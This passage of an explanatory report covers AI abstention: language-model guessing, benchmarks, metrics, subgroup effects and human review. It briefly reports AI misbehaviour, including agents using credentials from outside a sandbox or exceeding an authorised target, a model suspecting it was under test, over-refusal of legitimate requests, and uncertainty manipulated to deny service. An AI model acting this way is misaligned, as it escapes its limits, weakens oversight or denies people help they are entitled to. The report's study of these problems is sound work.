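- When advice returns after a gap, the display should mark the change or ask the operator to accept it. This follows from BEA's concern about the flight director, and none of these experiments tested it.

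It is less clear whether operators should see a number, a trend or a category. In the cockpit, a confidence trend improved trust, and people can learn what a misleading number means if they get quick feedback. Neither finding shows that a percentage would help a doctor who rarely learns the outcome. The best time to give a recommendation is also uncertain, because early advice can anchor a decision and late advice may arrive after it has been made.

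The hardest choice is whether to show the remaining scores when a system abstains on only one condition. Hiding them would prevent them from distracting clinicians from the missing one, but it would also remove good advice. In the clinicians' experiment, 23 patients had at least one unreliable score. Hiding every score for those patients would have removed 28 predictions that were mostly wrong and 41 that were mostly right. A display could instead keep the 41 and require clinicians to make a separate decision on each condition the system had not assessed, although they might come to click through that step without thinking.

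## Do language models decline when they should?

Language models can decline in plain words and explain what is missing, but they often answer anyway. On factual questions, the best models of late 2026 do far better than those of 2025, although some very capable ones still guess at most of what they don't know. Recent evidence is scarcer for questions that leave out essential information, which are common in hospitals.

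### Why a language model always has an answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it uses the softmax function, as classifiers do, to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. It writes "I don't know" the same way, so it is unlikely to give that reply unless training has made it a likely one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

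Such errors start in *pretraining*, when the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would cause errors even if every sentence in the collection were true. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, apart from some terms that are usually small. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't judge whether a date is the birthday of someone whose birthday it has never seen, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

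### What can stand in for "no answer"?

Developers can use token probabilities as a confidence score, but this can understate the model's confidence when the same answer has several wordings. If a model would write "heart attack" 40% of the time, "myocardial infarction" 35% and "MI" 15%, it gives that diagnosis a total probability of 90%, but the most likely wording has a probability of only 40%.

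Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The developer asks the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the *semantic entropy*, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If nine answers mean "heart attack" and one means "panic attack", the entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five diagnoses, it is 1.61. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without enough knowledge often gives arbitrary, contradictory answers. But a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it all ten times. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one.

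A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, but the model generates that answer the same way it generates any other text. Several studies cited in *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test of abstention, found that these confidence statements work poorly or don't carry over to new tasks. The COMPOSER sepsis system instead uses a separate calculator for the diagnosis.

The remaining option is to train the model to decline. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds a sentence to each question stating the reward for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.6 for declining means the model does better to answer only when it is more than 60% confident. A hospital could then ask for more caution by raising the stated reward, without retraining the model.

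Low confidence is also a poor guide to whether a question is unanswerable. A model asked which lung a surgeon removed from a patient who has had no operation might answer "the left" every time. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and found that telling them apart takes a different signal from telling right answers from wrong ones. A system therefore needs to check whether the question can be answered as well as whether its answer is likely to be right.

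### How ordinary grading rewards guessing

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that many false statements remain because of how the field grades its tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 20% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.2, while declining scores 0. Guessing has a higher expected score than declining at any confidence above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

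Grading models only on accuracy hides how often they give wrong answers instead of declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares the company's o4-mini with a newer model on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini was right slightly more often, but it gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions, compared with 26% for the newer model, which declined far more often.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The tester chooses a confidence target t, and each error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

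p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) The result is the same as Chow's rule with a cost of 1 − t for declining.

The proposal also requires the test to state the confidence target in its instructions. Otherwise a model that often abstains and one that rarely does could both be responding appropriately, and their ranking would depend on an unstated penalty. Kalai and colleagues want such targets in the main benchmarks, because a few special tests for false statements would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

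The argument shows how a model should behave to get the highest score, but not that test scores caused any particular model to guess. A single penalty also treats all errors as equally bad, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so it would not suit a hospital where a missed case of pneumonia is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions that a model should decline fall into six overlapping types. The dog in the table comes from the paper, and the other examples are made up:

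| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? |
| False premise | Why do antibiotics cure flu? |
| Stale | How many flu cases were there last week? |
| Subjective | Is a longer life better than a more comfortable one? |
| Underspecified context | My dog's prescription is 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? |
| Underspecified intent | Is it safe to take them together? |

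An abstention could be "I don't know", a request for missing information such as the dog's weight, or an answer that points out the false premise. Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample. The main measure was *recall*, the share of the questions a model should have declined that it did decline.

No model was best on every dataset. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

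Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. Some of the questions were mathematics problems with key facts deleted, and the models often invented the missing facts and then solved the problem. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

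The likely cause is the reward used in training. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of one model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of its training. Recall mostly rose during the first two stages, then fell after a third stage that rewarded answers software could verify as correct. This fits the argument about grading, although it comes from one family of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward for efficient reasoning helps, so the penalty for reasoning may also be avoidable.

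An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model without making them wrongly decline many more questions. Such an instruction is easy to add, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

### Medical questions with missing facts

The near-zero result came from MediQ, a set of medical questions that may omit essential facts about the patient. Answering without those facts carries a danger similar to prescribing for the dog without knowing its weight. At 5 mg/kg, a 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg, so a model that assumes a typical weight could be wrong by a factor of three.

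Some answers may have been useful despite the near-zero recall. Doctors often have to act before all the results are back, and a model that names the most likely diagnosis may help them. But a model that never mentions the missing result gives the doctor no reason to order the test.

Asking for more information can be a mistake too, as when one model in Yang and Wu's test asked for more evidence about patients whose descriptions were already complete. A useful test of medical models therefore has to include complete cases as well as incomplete ones.

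Models are harder to test on rare diseases because there are few questions about them. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, and finds that their behaviour on these questions reliably predicts their behaviour on questions about rare real concepts. A model that confidently describes an invented syndrome is probably also unreliable on a real one that few doctors have seen.

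### How do the models of 2026 do?

The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old. The clearest recent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall in fields including health, law and engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same penalty for wrong answers when the confidence target is 50%.

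Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports a top score of 40 by June 2026. On the current version, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

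A model can raise its net score by knowing more or by guessing less. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer roughly 70% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon does so only 11% of the time, which, together with its net score, implies that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. If partial answers count as abstentions, Fable 5.1 has a coverage of about 90% and a selective risk of 24%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a coverage of 63% and a selective risk of 7%.

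The better model depends on the cost of an error. With the same answers, their scores under different penalties would be roughly:

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 75% | 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 might decline more often if its instructions stated the penalty, so the last two rows describe an operator's system only if nobody has adjusted it.

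Newer models aren't always more willing to abstain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. Mythos 5 also combined knowledge with guessing. Its public version, Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy in June but 15th for avoiding false answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

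Decision support also depends on judgement, and a model that declines when it cannot recall a fact may still be overconfident in its judgements. An expert exercise on biological research found the newest model in this series, Mythos 5.2, "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. It tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

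### Refusing questions it could answer

Language models also refuse for safety reasons unrelated to confidence. A nurse treating an overdose might ask what dose of paracetamol is lethal, and a model could refuse because the question resembles one about suicide. This refusal is as unhelpful to the nurse as one caused by a lack of knowledge, and rewording the question might get an answer.

Developers have reduced some of these refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block risky requests to Fable. In early testing, they blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks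 on biology requests fell by about 40%. The classifiers still block most biology research tasks, and another Claude model answers those instead, so a hospital laboratory may not always get the model it tested.

A model can make fewer false statements but more unnecessary refusals. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate programming requests related to cybersecurity. A single "refusal rate" would combine refusals that avoid false statements with unnecessary ones. An operator needs to know whether the model lacked the facts, the question had no answer, or a safety rule applied, because each calls for a different next step.

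### Agents that act over many steps

An *agent* is a language model that can use software tools, for example to change a record or send an order. An agent can do harm before anyone reads its answer. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that rules for abstaining on single questions are therefore not enough.

Uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a task. If an agent is 95% likely to be right at each of ten independent steps, it passes a 90% confidence threshold at every step but has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right. A later step may also rely on an earlier guess as if it were a fact. In one case, a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo, and an analyst then used AI to turn the mistake into an intelligence report.

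Tests of agents reward guessing too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to a database test that checks only the final state of the table, so an agent that correctly guesses a record number scores the same as one that verifies it. Some graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent should pause before an action in three situations. In a hospital, these might be:

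- The order lacks a required detail, such as the patient's weight. The agent should ask for it.
- The agent can't confirm that an earlier order has been cancelled. It should check once, then hand the case to a person if the answer is still unclear.
- No doctor has approved this particular order. The agent should state exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval.

They tested these rules on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 tasks something was missing and the agent should have stopped. In the other 24 it had everything it needed. Seven models did the tasks with no special rules, with written instructions to pause, and with software that checked each action before it ran. The table gives the share of hazardous tasks stopped, followed by the share of safe tasks completed, for three of the models:

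| Model | No rules | Written instructions | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o safer, but it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, even though the user had already given approval. With every model, the software checks stopped more of the hazardous actions than the instructions did, and they restored most of the lost usefulness. The checks also run outside the model, so the agent can't skip them even if a message misleads it.

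The results are preliminary. There were only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the result on safe tasks by about 4 percentage points, and another language model had generated the tasks from only 24 originals. The software used a separate model to decide whether the user had given approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend showing that model only the user's latest message, which makes it harder to manipulate, but in the experiment it saw the whole conversation. Someone also has to write rules listing the required details and approvals for every tool. That is manageable for a system that only orders blood tests, but much harder for one connected to hundreds of hospital services.

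Newer models stop on their own more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computer environment. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox, so the right response was to stop. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

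Both tests measure whether an agent stays within its limits. An agent could pass them and still order the wrong dose because it had guessed the patient's weight, so a hospital would need to test separately how the agent handles missing details. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

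## How is abstention evaluated?

Coverage and selective risk describe a system at one threshold. To compare systems before anyone has chosen a threshold, researchers combine the results at every threshold into a single number. That number doesn't measure what happens to the cases the system declines. A full evaluation also counts those cases, compares results across groups of patients, and tests the people who take them over.

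### A risk-coverage curve from ten X-rays

Suppose the X-ray system has judged ten patients. An evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and finds that the 7th and 10th are wrong. The evaluator then sets the threshold so high that the system answers only the first case, and lowers it one case at a time:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
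| 1 to 6 | 10% to 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. In this example, the curve stays at zero up to 60% coverage and ends at 20%, the error rate when the system answers every case. A hospital that could accept a selective risk of 12% would let the system answer nine of the ten cases, but it would want far more than ten cases before trusting the curve.

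The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average selective risk over all these steps, so lower is better. The first six steps have zero risk, so the AURC here is (14.3 + 12.5 + 11.1 + 20)/10, or 5.8%.

### Why one confident error can dominate the area

An error on the most confident case counts in every selective risk. It adds 1/1 to the first, 1/2 to the second and so on down to 1/10 for the tenth, which raises the AURC by 29 percentage points. An error on the second most confident case raises it by 19 points, and an error on the least confident case raises it by 1 point.

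*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weighting is excessive. It replaces selective risk with *generalized risk*, which divides the wrong answers so far by all ten cases, including those the system has declined. The area under the new curve is the AUGRC. An error on the first case adds 10 points to it, one on the second adds 9, and one on the last adds 1.

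The change can reverse a comparison between systems. In the table, system A is the one above, and B and C are two others tested on ten cases each. The fourth column shows the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence.

| System | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7th, 10th | 80% | 88% | 5.8% | 5% |
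| B | 1st, 10th | 80% | 50% | 30.3% | 11% |
| C | 4th, 5th, 6th | 70% | 43% | 25.9% | 18% |

C makes more errors than B and is worse at ranking its answers. B scores better on the AUGRC, but C scores better on the AURC because B's most confident answer was wrong.

The AUGRC also has a plain meaning. It is the share of all patients who would get a wrong answer from the system, averaged over the possible thresholds. For a large test set, Traub and colleagues derive

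AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

where acc is the accuracy without abstention and AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order. A system that is 80% accurate therefore scores 2% with a perfect ranking and 10% with a random one. (With only ten cases, averaging step by step gives slightly higher figures, such as B's 11%.)

The choice of metric also affects comparisons of real methods. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On one dataset, a method that was more accurate than another, and better at ranking its correct answers above its errors, scored worse on AURC because a few of its 446 errors were made with high confidence. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the AURC partly reflected faults in the dataset's labels.

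Still, a hospital that would use only a system's most confident answers has good reason to worry about B. The AUGRC averages in thresholds that this hospital would never choose. Once a hospital has picked a threshold, the selective risk and coverage at that threshold are more useful than either area. Traub and colleagues also suggest calculating the area over only the relevant part of the curve.

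### How abstaining more can make a test look better

Medical researchers call a test result that is neither positive nor negative *indeterminate*. Suppose the X-ray system judges 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia:

| System's answer | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 | 45 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 90 |
| No pneumonia | 10 | 765 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients the test detects, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it clears. Both depend on what the evaluator does with the middle row:

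| Indeterminate cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 89% | 94% |
| Counted as "no pneumonia" | 80% | 95% |
| Counted as "pneumonia" | 90% | 85% |
| All counted as errors | 80% | 85% |

Leaving the indeterminate cases out rewards a system for abstaining. If the developers raised the threshold until the system detected 65 of the 100 sick patients, missed 5 and abstained on 30, its sensitivity on the remaining 70 would rise from 89% to 93%, even though it would detect 15 fewer sick patients.

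The best way to count indeterminate results depends on what the hospital does with those patients. If it sends them home, the second row is right. If it gives them all a CT scan, the third row is right, and the extra scans appear as lower specificity. The last row is a deliberate worst case that no hospital could produce, because it would have to send home only the sick ones of these patients and scan only the healthy ones.

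How inconclusive results are counted can greatly change a test's measured accuracy. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues reanalysed a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which 15% of results were inconclusive. With those results left out, 99% of positive scans were correct. But patients with an inconclusive scan would still have needed an examination of the bladder with a rigid scope, just like those with a positive one. When Shinkins and colleagues therefore counted inconclusive scans as positive, only 58% of positive results were correct. Sensitivity rose from 94% to 95%, so a reader who looked only at sensitivity would have missed the drop.

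### What the reporting guidelines ask for

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the main guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, with a checklist of 30 items. Under it, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, and include a diagram of how patients moved through the study and a table comparing test results with the patients' true condition.

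The accompanying explanation, EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, asks researchers to report how often these results occurred and why. It warns that ignoring them biases the accuracy figures unless they occur at random. An AI system's abstentions are almost never random, because the system abstains on cases that are difficult for it. In the IDx-DR trial of eye screening, for instance, excluding the 33 patients without a usable image would have removed ten who needed referral.

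STARD requires researchers to disclose their method but does not prescribe one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a three-row table, like the one above, and the worst-case count, which it calls "intention to diagnose". Shinkins and colleagues would put only valid results in that table and list unreadable ones separately with their causes. Separating the two is useful for an AI system because repeating the X-ray resolves only some abstentions.

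Many researchers do not follow the guideline. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies reported inconclusive results adequately. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies that one radiology journal published in 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% explained how they had handled indeterminate results. A 2025 version for AI, STARD-AI, keeps the original's core principles and adds items such as where the data came from, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. The additions make the checklist longer, which *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists as a possible barrier to its use.

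### Does abstention help every group of patients?

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. In the X-ray task, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are also the most likely to need treatment.

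Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have fluid but no tube or other device:

| | Right answers without abstention | Right answers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no device | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 840 of 900 (93%) | 780 of 800 (98%) |
| All patients | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 790 of 850 (93%) |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by 5 points but halves accuracy for the untreated patients. The model is most confident when no tube is visible, and for these patients that confidence is misplaced. Doku's condition for abstention to help holds across all patients but not within this group.

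Abstention improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but its effect on the worst-served group varied. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

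Low accuracy on a group before abstention is a good warning sign that abstention will make accuracy on the remaining answers worse. Suppose each answer is scored by the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong, and the group's scores form a bell curve. If the model is wrong more than half the time, the curve peaks below zero. Abstention removes the scores near zero, so as the model abstains more, confident errors make up a growing share of the remaining answers. Jones and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

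Jones and colleagues also tried a remedy called *group DRO*, which trains the model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. But developers have to think of the groups in advance and know which one each training case belongs to. The study also used datasets on which models were already known to learn misleading shortcuts, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

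Later work by Rabanser shows that a developer could deliberately make a model report false uncertainty about chosen cases, and so deny people a service, while its accuracy stays high. A lender could present such denials as caution. The proposed defence includes a calibration audit, which could reveal, for example, that the model is right 95% of the time on cases where it reports 55% confidence. The audit could detect this only if its data included people from the affected group.

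A subgroup test should therefore report both accuracy and coverage for each group, because one group may wait for a human far more often than another even when their accuracy is equal. The test also needs enough people to estimate accuracy precisely. With 10 right answers out of 50, as in the example, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 11% to 33%.

### Simulating a team from old decisions

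Accuracy on the answered cases doesn't measure performance on the declined ones. Researchers often use past data to estimate how well a human and the system perform together. They collect the system's answers and a person's independent decisions on the same cases, then use the system's answer when its confidence is above the threshold and the person's decision otherwise. Leibig and colleagues used this method in their German mammography simulation.

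The method lets researchers test hundreds of thresholds without taking up any radiologist's time. But it assumes that a person who receives a deferred case makes the same decision they would have made without the AI. Experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Bondi and colleagues both contradict this assumption.

The size of the resulting mistake equals the share of cases deferred multiplied by the change in human accuracy. Bondi and colleagues' system deferred on 1% of wildlife images. Telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, which would change the team's overall accuracy by about 0.035 points. If a system deferred on 40% of cases, the same 3.5-point gain would change overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

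Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the type of error. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments without AI and 42% when the AI abstained. If a system deferred on 200 patients who needed a treatment, a simulation using the 31% rate would predict 62 missed treatments, but the real number would be about 84.

Simulation is therefore reasonable for discarding bad thresholds, but not for deciding that a system is safe.

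### What should a team trial include?

Unlike PRAIM and the COMPOSER study, the clinicians' experiment tested an AI both with and without abstention. A stronger trial would have the following:

- Three groups, chosen at random: no AI, an AI that always answers, and the same AI with abstention. A separate group without AI avoids the problem of case order in the clinicians' experiment.
- The abstention rule the hospital would actually use, including its mistakes.
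- A realistic mix of cases, since a real system might defer much more or less often than the one in the experiment.
- The staff who will use the system. In the experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants but by 10 among physicians. Abstention won back 13 points for the first group and only 2 for the second, although the study was too small to test this difference.
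- An outcome chosen in advance, with missed and unnecessary treatments reported separately. Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but their paper concentrates on treatment decisions and puts diagnoses in an appendix. The two showed similar trends.
- A direct comparison between the two AI groups.

Such a trial would need about 1,560 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%, as in the experiment. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

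A trial should also measure time and workload. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained than when it gave all its predictions, which could mean that they thought more carefully or felt less sure.

### READY: how much human review does a target require?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate a whole workflow, including the human review. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. An organisation states how often the work must be right, and the method searches for the cheapest review policy that achieves it.

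In the simplest version, the system finishes every case, and a person reviews those below a confidence threshold. The reliability of the combined process is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is coverage, a is the system's accuracy on the cases nobody reviews, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If the system handles 70% of cases with 84% accuracy and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, R is 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 86%.

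Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent could answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". If the record didn't settle the question, "indeterminate" was the right answer. This distinguishes a justified judgment that the record is insufficient from an agent's doubts about its own work.

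They used half the cases to choose each agent's threshold, aiming 5 points above the target of 76%, and then kept that threshold fixed. On the other half, an agent qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on R reached 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the 5-point margin but only 46% without it, because a threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on another.

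| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence values were worse at identifying its errors. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either but still failed because its estimate was barely above the target. Better reviewers could not have changed that result because they had so few cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no usable threshold met the target, so it qualified only by sending every case to a person.

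Comparing agents by how much review they need at a single reliability target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. The nearest threshold available for Qwen gave 87% reliability, far above the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

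The calculation assumes that human accuracy, h, is 90% for every case, but nobody reviewed the cases. The cases an agent is unsure about may be hard for people too. Volunteers had correctly labelled 96% of the images Bondi and colleagues used to tune their system, while participants in their experiment correctly labelled only 58% of deferred images when they weren't told the AI had deferred. That gap overstates the difficulty of the deferred images, because the volunteers and participants were different people and the researchers had chosen images the AI got wrong half the time. Even so, 90% looks optimistic for difficult cases. A reviewer who sees the agent's finished answer may also be inclined to accept it.

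READY partly addresses this by calculating the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still qualify (last column of the table). A hospital could measure its own reviewers' accuracy on a sample of deferred cases and compare it with that minimum. Reviewers would have to be right about two-thirds of the time for Sonnet 5, which seems achievable, and 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4, which leaves less room for reviewer error.

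The basic formula also weights all errors equally, although an organisation can add a limit on severe ones. A reliability of 76% would be far too low for most treatment decisions, and with h at 90%, none of the policies tested could have exceeded 90% reliability.

### Testing on data the system has not seen

All these measures can look good on familiar data and fail elsewhere, so evaluators also test on later cases, other sites and deliberately damaged inputs. The threshold has to stay fixed during the test. Suppose two systems perform equally well on sharp X-rays, and an evaluator then blurs the images:

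| Images | Accuracy without abstention | System D: coverage, selective risk | System E: coverage, selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 86% | 60%, 5% | 60%, 5% |
| Slightly blurred | 75% | 35%, 6% | 58%, 15% |
| Badly blurred | 55% | 5%, 8% | 55%, 40% |

D detects the blur and abstains, while E keeps answering. A risk-coverage curve drawn only from blurred images could hide this difference, because E might still rank those images fairly well and so look safe at a new, much higher threshold. The hospital would still be using the old threshold.

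Random abstention is a useful baseline. An evaluator makes the system decline the same share of cases at random and checks whether using the confidence score works better. On film ratings that changed over time, Doku found that a score based on the number of past ratings did no better than random abstention. Accuracy failed to improve at as many steps with the score as with random abstention.

The same test should cover any separate model that predicts which cases will be difficult. Doku trained classifiers to spot cases with unusually large errors. Given a random pair of one difficult and one ordinary case, the classifiers correctly identified the difficult one 71% of the time on the training data, but only 61% to 62% of the time on new data. Guessing would give 50%.

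Some of the worst failures involved inputs that looked normal, so stress tests should not rely only on blur and noise, even though these are easy to produce. A test of a military system could include a record with a plausible but outdated classification, like the one for the school in Minab. A test of face recognition should include people who are not in the database, and a test of a hospital system should include patient records with an essential result removed. In these cases even a correct answer would be a guess, so the evaluator should count how often the system abstains or asks for more information.

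Once an agent has passed, READY still requires repeating the evaluation after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it receives.

### Which measure answers which question?

| Measure | What it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk and coverage | How often is the system wrong at this threshold, and how many cases does it answer? | Either figure can look excellent without the other |
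| AURC | How low is selective risk across all thresholds? | A few confident errors, or wrong labels, can decide it |
| AUGRC | What share of all cases get a wrong answer, averaged over thresholds? | It includes thresholds nobody would use |
| AUROC of confidence | Does the system give right answers more confidence than wrong ones? | It ignores how many answers are wrong |
| Expected calibration error | Does stated confidence match accuracy? | A score that is the same for everyone can be perfectly calibrated |
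| Sensitivity and specificity | How many sick patients does the test detect, and how many healthy ones does it clear? | Leaving out indeterminate cases rewards abstention |
| Accuracy and coverage by group | Who benefits from abstention, and who waits? | It misses groups nobody thought to check, and small groups give uncertain figures |
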